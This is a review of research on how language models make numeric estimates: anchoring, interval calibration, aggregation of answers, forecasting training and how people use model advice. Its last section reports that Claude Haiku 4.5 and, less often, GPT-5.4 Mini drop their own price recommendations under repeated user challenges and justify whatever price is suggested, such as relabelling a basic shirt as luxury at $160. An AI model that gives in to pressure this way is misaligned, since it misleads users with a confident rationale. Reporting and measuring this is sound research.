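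Restoring the anchor or the words "higher" and "lower" had a noticeable effect only in the first half of the network's 32 layers. Irrelevant numbers, such as one from a slot machine, had a weaker effect. The model's own reply of "higher" or "lower" had little effect. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow, meaning it happens mainly in the early layers.

The evidence for this is weak. It comes from only ten questions, all chosen because the model had been anchored on them. The method can also make an effect look confined to early layers when it isn't. To influence the answer, information about the anchor has to move from the anchor's position in the text to the position where the model writes its answer. After that, restoring the activation at the anchor's position changes little, even if later layers still use the information.

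### Tracing the connections that carry an anchor

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (June 2026), Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman traced how the anchor's influence travels through the network. They studied base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 100 estimation questions converted to multiple choice with nine options. In one question, the correct answer is 27 days and the anchors are 15 and 49. A sentence about a slot machine came before each question and contained either an anchor or, in the control version, a string of X's of the same length.

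The measure was the score of the correct option minus the score of the option matching the anchor. Anchors lowered this difference in all four models. The drop was largest in the post-trained Qwen model with high anchors, where the odds of the correct option relative to the anchor fell by a factor of about 1,200. Yet the average answer moved by only a fifth of the range between the lowest and highest options, probably because the model strongly favored one answer without the anchor.

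Testing every connection separately would take too long, so Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman estimated each one's importance from how much the anchor changed its activity and how sensitive the score difference was to that change. They then set the most important connections to their activity in the control run and everything else to its activity in the anchored run. If this restored the original score difference, those connections carried most of the anchor's effect.

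Averaged over sets of all sizes, the best ranking of connections restored 92% to 97% of the difference, while ranking whole components with the same method restored 60% to 71%. This suggests that anchoring depends more on pathways through the network than on a few biased components, though connections can also be selected more precisely because they are smaller. Larger sets raise the averages. With only the top 5% of connections, the post-trained Llama model restored 41% of the difference for low anchors.

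Low and high anchors mostly acted through the same pathways. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for both, and a set of connections chosen for one direction worked almost as well for the other. The stronger effect of high anchors that Owusu and Feldman found in their earlier study therefore does not require a separate mechanism.

Post-training changed which connections mattered most. For low anchors, the base Qwen model's own top 5% of connections restored 92% of the difference, but the top 5% from its post-trained version restored only 29%. A change to the network that reduces anchoring in one version of a model may therefore not reduce it in another.

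The important connections were also in different places in the two families. In Llama they were mostly in the first half of the network, which partly agrees with Huang and colleagues' result for the same model. In Qwen they were mostly in the middle and later layers, so anchoring is not always shallow.

The multiple-choice format may have affected these results. With nine options, the post-trained Qwen model's answers moved toward both the low and the high anchor on 66% of questions, but with two options they did so on only 2%. In an open question, the anchor isn't one of a fixed set of choices and the model writes its estimate token by token, so other connections may matter more. Huang and colleagues' patching, Valencia-Clavijo's attribution and this tracing of connections all used models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and much larger models might process anchors differently.

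## Tests of methods for correcting estimates

Editing a network's connections requires access to its weights, which users of most commercial models don't have. These users can still correct the model's answers, combine several answers, or change how they ask. Developers can also train a model to give better-calibrated estimates.

### How conformal calibration works

If a model's intervals missed many answers in the past, a user can measure those misses and widen new intervals accordingly. Conformal calibration is a standard way to do this. It needs a set of questions with known answers, called the calibration set. Epstein and colleagues used this version:

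1. Ask the model for an interval from L to U on each of the n questions in the calibration set.
2. Score each interval by how far the true value y lies outside it, s = max(L − y, y − U). The score is negative if y is inside.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the k-th, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. Here 1 − α is the nominal level, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. On every new question, lower L and raise U by this score.

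Suppose a company has asked a model for 80% intervals on nine completed repairs, and the scores in days are −3, −2, −1, −1, 0, 1, 2, 4 and 9. Then k = ⌈0.8 × 10⌉ = 8, and the eighth score is 4. The company therefore widens each new interval by 4 days at both ends, so 10 to 14 days becomes 6 to 18 days. If the eighth score had been negative, the intervals would have shrunk.

With 500 questions and a 90% target, 0.9 × 501 is 450.9, so k is 451. If a new question comes from the same source as the other 500, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 501 among all 501 scores. The widened interval contains the answer if the new score is no higher than the 451st-lowest old score, which has a probability of at least 451/501, or just over 90%. This reasoning doesn't depend on how the model chose its intervals or on the shape of its errors.

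High nominal levels require many questions. At 99.8%, the highest level in FermiEval, k is 500, so the worst miss determines how much every interval widens. With fewer than 499 questions, there would be no kth score to use.

### Results on Fermi questions and unpublished statistics

Coverage came close to the target for all three main models on one half of FermiEval's questions when the margins were fitted on the other half. The average interval score, where lower is better, fell by 25% at the 90% level, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%.

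The large improvement at 99% partly reflects how bad the stated intervals were. Epstein and colleagues kept only questions with answers between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰. Giving that whole range every time would score 200, but the models' stated 99% intervals did worse, scoring between 238 and 322. After widening, they scored between 109 and 125. A fixed interval from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁴⁰, which contains the vast majority of the answers, would score 60 plus penalties for the few answers outside it, so it might have done about as well as the widened intervals without using a model. At the 90% level, the widened intervals scored 21 to 23, so they were much more informative than that fixed interval.

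This version adds the same margin to every interval. Hobor and colleagues instead divided each past error by the width of the model's interval, then multiplied the width of each new interval by the k-th ratio. If a model gives wider intervals on harder questions, this method keeps them proportionally wider. Coverage of the 95% intervals had been between 9% and 44%, and the method raised it to near 95% for most combinations of model, reasoning effort and subject.

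The ratio was usually between 2 and 5. Hobor and colleagues describe this as making the intervals two to five times as wide, but their formula places each end of the new interval that many original widths from the estimate, which makes the intervals four to ten times as wide. For an estimate of 30%, a range of 27% to 33% would become 18% to 42% with a ratio of 2, and 0% to 60% with a ratio of 5, which is too wide to have much practical value.

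Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 past answers for each model and subject, but the formula needs at least 19 for 95% intervals. Their own calibration sets had at most 30 questions. With 30, the largest ratio sets the width of every new interval, so one error in the answer key could make all of them far too wide.

### The guarantee is an average

Conformal calibration guarantees coverage only on average, over questions like those in the calibration set. Suppose half of the questions are easy, with a typical error of 0.3 on a base-10 log scale, and half are hard, with a typical error of 1.0. If the model gives equally wide intervals on all of them and the errors follow bell curves, conformal calibration will widen the intervals to about a factor of 19 in each direction. Coverage will then average 90%, but it will be nearly 100% on the easy questions and only 80% on the hard ones. To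 reach 90% coverage in both groups, the intervals would have to span a factor of 3 in each direction on the easy questions and 44 on the hard ones.

A correction that works on average may not work for a single decision. A founder estimating the market for a new kind of sensor can't tell whether that question is easy or hard. There may also be no suitable calibration set, since questions about ants and tennis balls have little in common with questions about market sizes. OpenEstimate's results suggest that a margin learned from one subject can make intervals on another worse.

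The 90% coverage guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so coverage after calibrating on an unlucky set of 500 questions could be 87% or 88%. A new model or a reworded prompt can change the size of the errors, so users have to recalculate the margin.

Qin and Andriushchenko point out that conformal methods adjust the output of an existing predictor and don't test whether a model can produce well-calibrated intervals itself. A good result with widened intervals is therefore no reason to trust the model's original ones.

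### Intervals from token probabilities

A user without a calibration set may be able to build intervals from token probabilities, as Epstein and colleagues did with GPT-4o-mini's single-exponent answers. They added the probabilities of the possible exponents, starting with the most probable, until the total exceeded the nominal level. The interval ran from the smallest exponent counted to the largest.

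| Nominal level | Coverage, stated interval | Coverage, token probabilities | Score, stated interval | Score, token probabilities | Score, conformal calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

Coverage rose at every level, but at 90% the interval score got worse. The way the intervals were built could explain this. Suppose the model gives 6 a probability of 60%, 7 a probability of 25%, 20 a probability of 6%, 5 a probability of 5% and 8 a probability of 4%. The three most probable values add up to 91%, so the interval runs from 6 to 20, a width of 14. An interval from 5 to 8 would hold 94% of the probability with a width of 3. Choosing the shortest interval that holds the required probability would avoid such cases.

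The extra coverage outweighed the extra width at 95% and 99%, where misses carry larger penalties. Conformal calibration scored better at all three levels. Token probabilities require only one short answer and no past questions, but the interfaces for the Claude and Grok models didn't provide enough of them for this test.

### Taking the median of many answers

A user can also ask the same question many times and take the median answer. This resembles the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that the median guess of a group is often better than most individual guesses. *Probing LLM World Models* (Chuang, Narendran and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on three data sets. MARBLES asks about physical quantities, such as how many marbles fit in a cup. FUTURE has 15 questions about quantities in 2024, after the models' training data ended. ELECPRED has 51 questions about the 2024 US presidential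 election.

*Probing LLM World Models* tested ten Llama, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT models. The median of a model's answers was consistently more accurate than the mean, the most common answer, or the single answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable token. The median has an advantage over the mean because one extreme answer can badly distort the mean. If five answers are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 5,000, the median is 70 and the mean is 1,052.

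The median can't remove an error that all the answers share. If a city has 50 piano tuners and a model answers 150, 180, 200, 220 and 260, the median is 200, which is four times the true number.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* measured how much of the error is shared. It split the error of each answer, on a log scale, into the model's average error on that question and the random variation around it. For the average of N independent answers,

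average squared error = shared part + random part / N.

Across 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 Fermi questions, the error shared by a model's answers to the same question accounted for 91% of the variance in a typical model's errors. With that much shared error, averaging infinitely many answers would help only as much as averaging 1.1 answers (1/0.91) with independent errors. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by 1.7% for the median model and by 5.4% at most. If the answers had been unbiased on every question, averaging would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%.

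Chuang and colleagues' larger gains fit this explanation. On 15 of their questions about objects in containers, the shared part of the error was smaller, at 76%. One model, gpt-oss-20b, reduced its error by 22% on these questions, though the median model's reduction was still only 2%. According to *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Chuang and colleagues also found large gains for weak models and none for the strongest. A user can tell roughly whether more answers would help by asking the same question five times and checking whether the answers nearly agree, in which case more won't help.

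Close agreement among a model's repeated answers is also poor evidence that they are accurate. If the answers share 91% of their error variance and the errors follow a bell curve, an interval containing the middle 90% of the answers would contain the true value only about 40% of the time. Epstein and colleagues' idea of combining the ends of many sampled intervals would have the same problem if those ends shared an error.

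### Debate, mixed teams and a straight-line correction

The same study tried several other ways to reduce the shared error. In one, five copies of a model read each other's answers and revised their own, twice. The spread of the answers fell by 93%, but the shared error barely changed. Total error was 2.1% lower than for a single answer, and the method required generating fifteen answers instead of one. The error fell at least as much when the copies revised their answers without seeing the others'. The debate therefore made the copies agree much more but improved their accuracy only slightly, so a user who took their agreement as a sign of confidence would be misled.

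Combining different models helped more than combining answers from one model, since different models' errors overlap less. A mixture of five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams that each used only one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model.

Another method tried to prevent arithmetic mistakes by having the model list the factors in its estimate and a program multiply them. This made the estimates worse, with the share of answers wrong by more than a factor of 100 rising from 52% to 67%. The factors were the main source of error, and a product of several wrong factors can be further off than one rough guess.

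If a model tends to overestimate, a user who has past questions with known answers can also fit a straight line that predicts the log of the true value from the log of the estimate. On questions not used for fitting, this correction brought the error of 30-answer averages to 4.3% below that of a single answer, compared with 1.5% below without it. The line removed the models' overall tendency to guess high but left the errors specific to each question. It also couldn't stop the models from overestimating small quantities and underestimating large ones, because the estimate alone doesn't show which kind of quantity it is for. An estimate of a million may be for a true value of a thousand or a billion.

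All 15 models were small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and ran without extended reasoning. Current flagship models may make different errors, although Zou and Liu's test of the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a similar result.

### Asking for several estimates in one reply

Jhang tested an alternative to repeated sampling that takes less compute. The model gives five estimates in a single reply, each with a weight for how likely it is. The weights add up to 1, and the final estimate is the weighted average. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the probability that a keen birdwatcher drives a truck for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club. When prompted for one number, it gave 2%. When prompted for five, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, for an average of 1.925%. The five numbers aren't independent, because the model writes each one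 after the numbers before it.

The format reduced anchoring by random numbers in Qwen3-8B and increased it in gpt-oss-120B. The anchoring index fell from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B and rose from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120B. With Jhang's anchors, the gap between the estimates after the high and low anchors shrank to 32% for Qwen3-8B and grew to 17% for gpt-oss-120B.

Jhang preregistered part of the research by publishing the hypotheses and tests before collecting the data. This prevents a researcher from choosing comparisons afterward because they turned out well. The two changes in anchoring weren't among the preregistered tests, so they are weaker evidence than the preregistered results. A preregistered test of the same change in Claude Sonnet 5.5 found no significant difference.

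Eleven of the 45 preregistered tests in the main experiment showed an effect in the predicted or tested direction. Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set in advance as worth caring about, and it made the estimates worse. When gpt-oss-120B had read that an event had happened, and so should have given it a probability of 100%, asking for five estimates instead of one increased its average error by 10.7 percentage points.

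A later preregistered experiment separated the effect of asking for several estimates from the effect of asking for weights. Four models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 26B, solved problems with exact answers. Some problems required updating a probability given new evidence. Others gave either the success rates or the failure rates of two groups and asked for the overall success rate. The table shows average errors in percentage points, and the last column shows how much the answer differed between the success-rate and failure-rate wordings.

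| What the prompt asked for | Error, updating a probability | Error, combining two groups | Gap between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 5.1 | 7.9 | 9.2 |
| Arithmetic step by step | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Several estimates without weights | 7.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.5 | 2.1 | 4.0 |

Asking for weights increased all three measures, by 2.8, 2.1 and 3.9 points. When Jhang ignored the model's weights and took a simple average of the same estimates, the error changed by less than 0.1 point, so asking for weights must have changed the estimates themselves. The weighted format reduced the error on the two-group problems compared with asking for one number, but most of that improvement came from Gemma.

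Arithmetic did best because these problems can be solved exactly. Nobody can calculate the size of an unfamiliar market exactly, so the formats may rank differently for Fermi estimates.

A preregistered follow-up with four models did not confirm two of Jhang's exploratory results. In the first, Qwen3-8B made smaller errors in updating probabilities when it answered on a scale from 0 to 13 instead of 0 to 100. In the follow-up, the 0-to-13 scale increased the average error by 7 to 8 points. In the second, asking for a single best estimate first and then five more in ascending order worked better. The follow-up tested both parts of this format and found no significant effect of either across the four models.

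### Training on forecasting questions

Training can improve calibration directly if the reward depends on both the answer and the probability the model states. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used this approach to train OpenForecaster, a version of Qwen3-8B, on about 52,000 questions. Language models wrote the questions from news articles published up to April 2025. One question is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by a certain date. OpenForecaster gives a name and the probability that it is right.

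Chandak and colleagues scored the probability with a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected score is

p × (1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q²,

which is highest when q equals p. A reward for accuracy alone is the same whatever q is, so it doesn't discourage a model from always claiming to be certain. Training with that reward led to a negative average Brier score, worse than stating 0% every time.

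When trained with the Brier score alone, the model answered "Unknown" to about 40% of the questions. A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of at most 0.0025, so the model gained almost nothing by guessing. Chandak and colleagues added 1 point for every right answer, which raises that maximum to 0.0525 without changing the best value of q. The share of "Unknown" answers dropped to about 4%, and accuracy improved.

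On 302 new questions about events from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than the much larger gpt-oss-120B. It gave more correct answers than Qwen3-235B but fewer than some other models. Its calibration also improved on three tests of knowledge and reasoning unrelated to forecasting.

Later studies trained models on forecast probabilities in similar ways. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared several proper scores as rewards, and all improved the Brier score and calibration on 965 new questions. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), training on about 2,100 questions reduced the average gap between Qwen3.5-35B's stated probabilities and the observed frequencies from 18.5 to 12.8 percentage points. On 104 questions where the market price was between 30% and 70%, the trained model scored 0.274 (lower is better), slightly better than Claude Opus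 4.5 at 0.281 but worse than the market price at 0.232.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that training a model with rewards based on a single outcome can teach it to rationalize that outcome. If an unlikely event happens, the reward favors reasoning that made it seem likely. The survey also cites a case in which adjusting a model's forecasts afterward with a separate calibrator worked better than training the model to forecast.

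These three studies don't show that the training would improve intervals, because Chandak and colleagues removed questions with numeric answers from their training data, and the other two studies scored the probabilities of events.

### Rewarding a model for its spread of numbers

In *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2026) sampled twelve guesses for each question during training and scored them together with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). They rewarded each guess by how much it improved the score of the whole set. The more obvious reward for numeric answers, the negative squared error of each guess, favors guesses close together even when the model should be unsure.

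In one example, the true value is 5 and the guesses are 3, 4 and 8. Together, the three guesses have a CRPS of 0.89 (lower is better).

| Guess | Reward from squared error | CRPS without this guess | Reward from CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 4 | −1 | 1.25 | 0.36 |
| 8 | −9 | 1.25 | 0.36 |

The guess of 8 gets the largest penalty under squared error, but under the CRPS it gets as much reward as the guess of 4, because without it all the guesses would be too low.

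Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to predict the speed and memory use of computer programs and three properties of molecules. They used the spread of 32 guesses to make 90% intervals and applied the same correction to the spread for every training method. The share of correct answers inside the intervals differed from 90% by an average of 42 percentage points after training with squared error, 15 after ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers, and 3 after training with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Training with the CRPS also made the average of the guesses more accurate.

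This is the clearest evidence that training can make a model's numeric uncertainty match its errors. It also suggests that the spread of repeated answers can be more informative than it was for the small models on Fermi questions. But Park and colleagues trained and tested the model on the same types of task, with thousands of examples for the programs. They also measured the spread of its guesses rather than the ranges it states, which might still be too narrow.

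Two other studies use the CRPS. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) trained gpt-oss-20B to spread probability over eight ranges for how much faster a program would run. One of its rewards uses the CRPS, which penalizes probability more the farther it is from the correct range. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) calculates the CRPS from the model's digit probabilities, so it doesn't need to sample whole answers. Checking every possible threshold would be slow, so the method picks a few at random and weights them to give the right result on average.

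### Requirements and limits of each method

| Method | What it needs | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal calibration | Similar questions with known answers, at least 9 for 90% intervals and 99 for 99% | Average coverage | Inaccurate estimates, and low coverage on the hardest questions |
| Token probabilities | A model whose provider reveals them | Most of GPT-4o-mini's shortfall in coverage | Coverage 5 to 9 points too low, and a worse interval score at 90% |
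| Median of many answers | Repeated runs of the same prompt | Random variation and wild answers | Errors that all the answers share |
| Straight-line correction | Similar questions with known answers | A general tendency to guess too high or too low | Errors specific to each question |
| Several weighted estimates in one reply | One longer reply | Much of the anchoring in Qwen3-8B | More anchoring in gpt-oss-120B, and larger errors in updating probabilities |
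| Training with a proper score | Access to the model's weights and usually thousands of questions with known answers | Calibration on similar questions | Unknown effects on Fermi estimates and stated intervals |

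## Studies of people who take a model's estimates as advice

A range that is too narrow can lead to an expensive decision even when the best guess in the middle is exactly right. The size of the loss depends on how the person uses the range.

### What a narrow interval can cost

Suppose a shop has to order stock for a season. It buys each unit for $1 and sells it for $10, and leftover units are worthless, so it loses $9 in profit for each unit it is short and $1 for each unit left over. Demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30.

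Ordering one more unit saves $9 if a customer wants it and wastes $1 if nobody does. The extra unit is worth buying as long as there is more than a 10% chance of selling it. The best order is therefore the quantity q for which

probability that demand is at most q = shortage cost / (shortage cost + leftover cost) = 9 / (9 + 1) = 90%.

Here that is 100 + 1.28 × 30, or about 138 units.

The shop doesn't know the true distribution, so it asks a model, which gives a range of 80 to 120 with 90% confidence. The midpoint is exactly right, but a bell curve with that range has a standard deviation of only about 12, so the shop orders about 116.

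| Order | Chance of running short | Average units short | Average units left over | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 138 | 10% | 1.4 | 39.9 | $53 |
| 116 | 30% | 5.8 | 21.3 | $73 |

Trusting the interval raises the expected cost by 39%. If a leftover unit cost as much as a missing one, the best order would be 100 regardless of the interval's width, so the narrow interval would not raise the expected cost.

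The model's 90% interval in this example contains actual demand only half the time. Some published results are almost as bad. In *Predictive Credit* (2026), which tests forecasts of machine-learning experiments, 80% intervals contained between 46% and 54% of the outcomes. If the model's intervals were that narrow, the shop would order about 120 units at an expected cost of $65. GPT-5.4's 90% intervals in QuantSightBench contained the true value 75% of the time. With intervals like those, the shop would order 127 units at an expected cost of $57, about 8% above the minimum. Moderate overconfidence adds little to the cost in this example, but the cost rises quickly as intervals get narrower.

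### Letting the model choose the order

The shop could also ask the model how much to order instead of asking for an interval. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many will sell. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, gave it to GPT-4, GPT-4o and a small Llama model. Each unit sold for 12 francs and cost either 3 or 9. The researchers told the models that any demand from 1 to 300 was equally likely, and gave them the actual demand after each of 15 rounds. The table shows the models' average orders next to those of people in an experiment from 2000.

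| | Unit cost of 3 francs | Unit cost of 9 francs |
|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 75 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| Llama 8B | 148 | 158 |
| People | 177 | 134 |

The models' orders stayed too close to the average demand of about 150. Overconfidence can't explain these errors, because the models had the correct demand distribution. At a unit cost of 3 francs, ordering 182 instead of 225 lowers the expected profit by only about 4%. At a unit cost of 9 francs, ordering 175 would lose about 84 francs per round on average, while the best order would earn about 115.

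The one exception was when demand had a long upper tail and units were cheap. GPT-4 then ordered 3 units more than the best quantity, and GPT-4o ordered 1 more. The best quantity was only 165, so any order near the average was close to it.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the models the formula for the best order and moved demand to between 901 and 1,200. When every demand was equally likely, GPT-4o's average orders were within about one unit of the best order, and GPT-4's were within 13. Llama 8B still ordered 123 units too few at the low unit cost. Liu and colleagues conclude that the biases persist even with the formula, but GPT-4o's had almost disappeared. They also attribute GPT-4's errors to overthinking, which may explain its small remaining errors, but without the formula its orders were about as far from the best as GPT-4o's.

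All three models are old, and current ones may well solve this textbook problem. A shop can avoid the risk by asking the model only for the distribution of demand and calculating the order itself.

The models also reacted too strongly to the latest demand, which contained no information about the next one. After its largest misses, GPT-4o moved its next order toward the last demand 83% to 100% of the time, compared with 17% to 38% for people. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-4o's stock forecasts, which relied too much on recent returns.

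### Managers who asked ChatGPT about a share price

This habit may have affected an experiment reported in *Harvard Business Review*. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price. Çelebi (2025) describes the design in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*. Participants looked at a chart of the recent price, which had risen sharply, and privately forecast the price one month later. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the question with colleagues in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Afterward, everyone gave a new forecast.

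The ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while the discussion groups lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' new forecasts proved less accurate than their original ones, and the discussion groups' new forecasts proved more accurate.

The study found the difference in optimism across hundreds of people, but it measured accuracy against a single share price. Suppose the original average forecast of $140 was the best possible, and the actual price varies around it with a standard deviation of $15. (Both numbers are invented.) The ChatGPT users move to about $145 and the discussion groups to about $138, which is closer to the best forecast. The ChatGPT users would still be closer to the actual price in 46% of months. Recruiting more managers wouldn't help, because they would all be forecasting the same price. A fair test of accuracy would need many shares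 and many months.

The experiment also had no group that reconsidered their forecasts alone. Discussion lets people average their views, which often improves forecasts by itself, so ChatGPT may look worse here than it would compared with managers working alone.

Parra-Moyano and colleagues also report that ChatGPT made the managers more overconfident. According to Çelebi, they measured overconfidence by how often people gave a forecast with decimals. This is weak evidence, because someone who copies "$142.50" from a chatbot isn't necessarily more certain than someone who writes "$140". Asking for a 90% interval before and after the consultation would have measured overconfidence directly.

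### Forecasters with a good or a bad assistant

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) had more encouraging results. In November 2023, 991 online recruits forecast six quantities for the end of the year, including refugee arrivals across the Mediterranean, the number of commercial flights and the exchange rate of the ruble. All could chat with an assistant while they worked.

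One group had GPT-4 Turbo as an assistant, told to reason like a superforecaster and give uncertainty ranges. Another group had the same model, told to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group had an older, weaker model that was told not to make forecasts.

The table shows the errors, measured for each question in standard deviations of the control group's errors. Lower is better.

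| | Control group | Superforecaster assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average error without the bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Group median, six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Group median without the bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The bitcoin question asked for the network's hash rate, a measure of its computing power. Many participants seem to have given the price of a bitcoin instead, a far smaller number. Users of the overconfident assistant gave a median answer about 100,000 times higher, which happened to be closer to the truth. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to leave this question out only after seeing the results, so the second and fourth rows are weaker evidence than a planned test. Leaving it out is still reasonable if people misunderstood the question.

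The overconfident assistant reduced the average error even without the bitcoin question, although its own forecasts were poor. When Schoenegger and colleagues asked it the six questions directly, every answer was too high, by between 13% and 471%. Its forecast for the number of flights was 46% too high, yet its users had an average error of only 0.03 on that question, compared with 0.39 in the control group. Few people know how many commercial flights operate in a day, and an uninformed guess may be wrong by a factor of ten, so even an inaccurate forecast like this one prevents much larger mistakes.

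The disadvantage appears in the group medians. A few wild answers barely affect a median, so preventing them improves it little. When the bitcoin question is excluded, the overconfident assistant made the group median almost twice as bad as the control group's. An organization that already takes the median of its employees' forecasts could therefore lose accuracy if they all consult the same biased model.

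The experiment compares a model that gives numbers with one that doesn't. It can't show how people would have done without AI, because the control group also had an AI assistant. It also can't isolate the effect of stating a range, because the two GPT-4 Turbo assistants differed in forecast accuracy as well.

### Why advice can help in one case and hurt in another

The two experiments are compatible if a model's estimate helps most when people know little about the quantity. The managers had just seen Nvidia's share price, so their forecasts were already roughly the right size. ChatGPT could add little about the price level, but it could still push their forecasts up or down. The online participants often didn't know whether the answer was in the thousands or the millions, so a rough figure improved their estimates. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly, because neither varied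 how much people knew.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) had 69 people make forecasts about city services, see numerical advice and revise their answers. When the advice came from two AI systems, people gave their original forecast only about a third of the weight in their final answer. If someone's own forecast is 100 and both systems estimate 130, the final answer would be about 120. About two thirds of any error that the systems share would therefore carry over into the decision.

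People are more influenced by confident advice. According to Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance*, people changed their answers far more often when an AI system's stated confidence was 80% to 90%. Overstated confidence can therefore improve decisions if the advice is good and people would otherwise ignore it. This may partly explain why Schoenegger and colleagues' overconfident assistant helped.

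The same influence does harm when the advice is wrong. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports experiments in which people received wrong answers from an AI system. The share of "I don't know" responses fell from 44% to 3% and accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while average confidence rose from 30% to 76%. Typical advice is more accurate, so the fall in accuracy is weak evidence about everyday use. The drop in "I don't know" responses is more worrying for estimates of unpublished quantities, where "I don't know" is often the right answer. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who relied on the advice became more confident in both the AI system and themselves.

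### Whether people use a stated range

In principle, people can use the width of a range to decide how much weight to give an estimate. Someone whose own guess is accurate to within 10% should give little weight to a model's estimate if its range is 50 to 200. But if people take the middle of a range and ignore its width, better-calibrated ranges won't improve their decisions much.

*Ambiguous Reliability and the Weight of Advice* (Nguyen, 2026) describes an experiment on a closely related question, registered in August 2026. Participants receive a range for an advice system's accuracy, then give their own interval for it. Nguyen can then estimate how much of the range's midpoint and how much of its width participants adopt.

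Ranges also helped in a house-price experiment, *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026). Some participants saw explanations of how different a house would have to be for the AI system to predict another price. Only explanations that used ranges both improved people's understanding of the system and made them more willing to let it make the estimate. These ranges didn't express uncertainty about the price, so the result doesn't show how people would react to an estimate such as "$300,000 to $500,000".

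### How a suggested price changes the advice

People also influence the advice they get. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to price a premium T-shirt. The prompt gave the $12 unit cost, the target profit margin and competing products' prices. Without a suggestion, the median recommendation was $65 for Claude and $58 for GPT.

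In one design, the first request mentioned a price suggested by someone such as an intern, a manager or the consulting firm McKinsey. In the other, the model first recommended its own price. The user then asked "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and added the suggested price and its source. If the model didn't adopt that price, the user repeated the challenge up to four more times. The table shows how often each model recommended exactly the suggested price.

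| Suggested price | Claude: in first request | Claude: after one challenge | Claude: after up to five | GPT: in first request | GPT: after one challenge | GPT: after up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10, below cost | 0% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| About 55% below the model's own price | 3% | 84% | 99.5% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| About 20% below | 23% | 99.6% | 100% | 5% | 26% | 69% |
| About 20% above | 15% | 98% | 100% | 7% | 32% | 68% |
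| About 55% above | 0.1% | 64% | 99% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 11% |
| $160, far above the premium range of $40 to $95 | 0% | 13% | 83% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the first request included the price, both models behaved fairly sensibly. Their anchoring index, the share of the gap between two suggestions that carries over into the recommendations, fell as the suggestions became less plausible. With suggestions about 20% below and above the models' own prices, the index calculated from average recommendations was 0.45 for Claude and 0.69 for GPT. With suggestions of $10 and $160, it was 0.04 and 0.12. Claude also moved its recommendation further when a suggestion that was 20% too low was attributed to McKinsey ($7.92) than when it was attributed to an intern ($2.66).

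Counting only exact matches understates the suggestion's effect on GPT, which often recommended a price close to the suggested one. When the suggested price was about 20% above GPT's own, 85% of its recommendations were within $2 of the suggestion.

After a challenge, Claude almost always gave in to a moderate suggestion, whoever had made it. When an intern suggested a price 20% below Claude's own, Claude gave in 99% of the time. In one conversation, Claude recommended $48 for a shirt and called it a premium basic. After hearing that an intern had suggested $160, it recommended that price and called the same shirt a luxury product. A user who saw only the second answer would find a coherent argument for the price and no sign that it came from an intern's suggestion.

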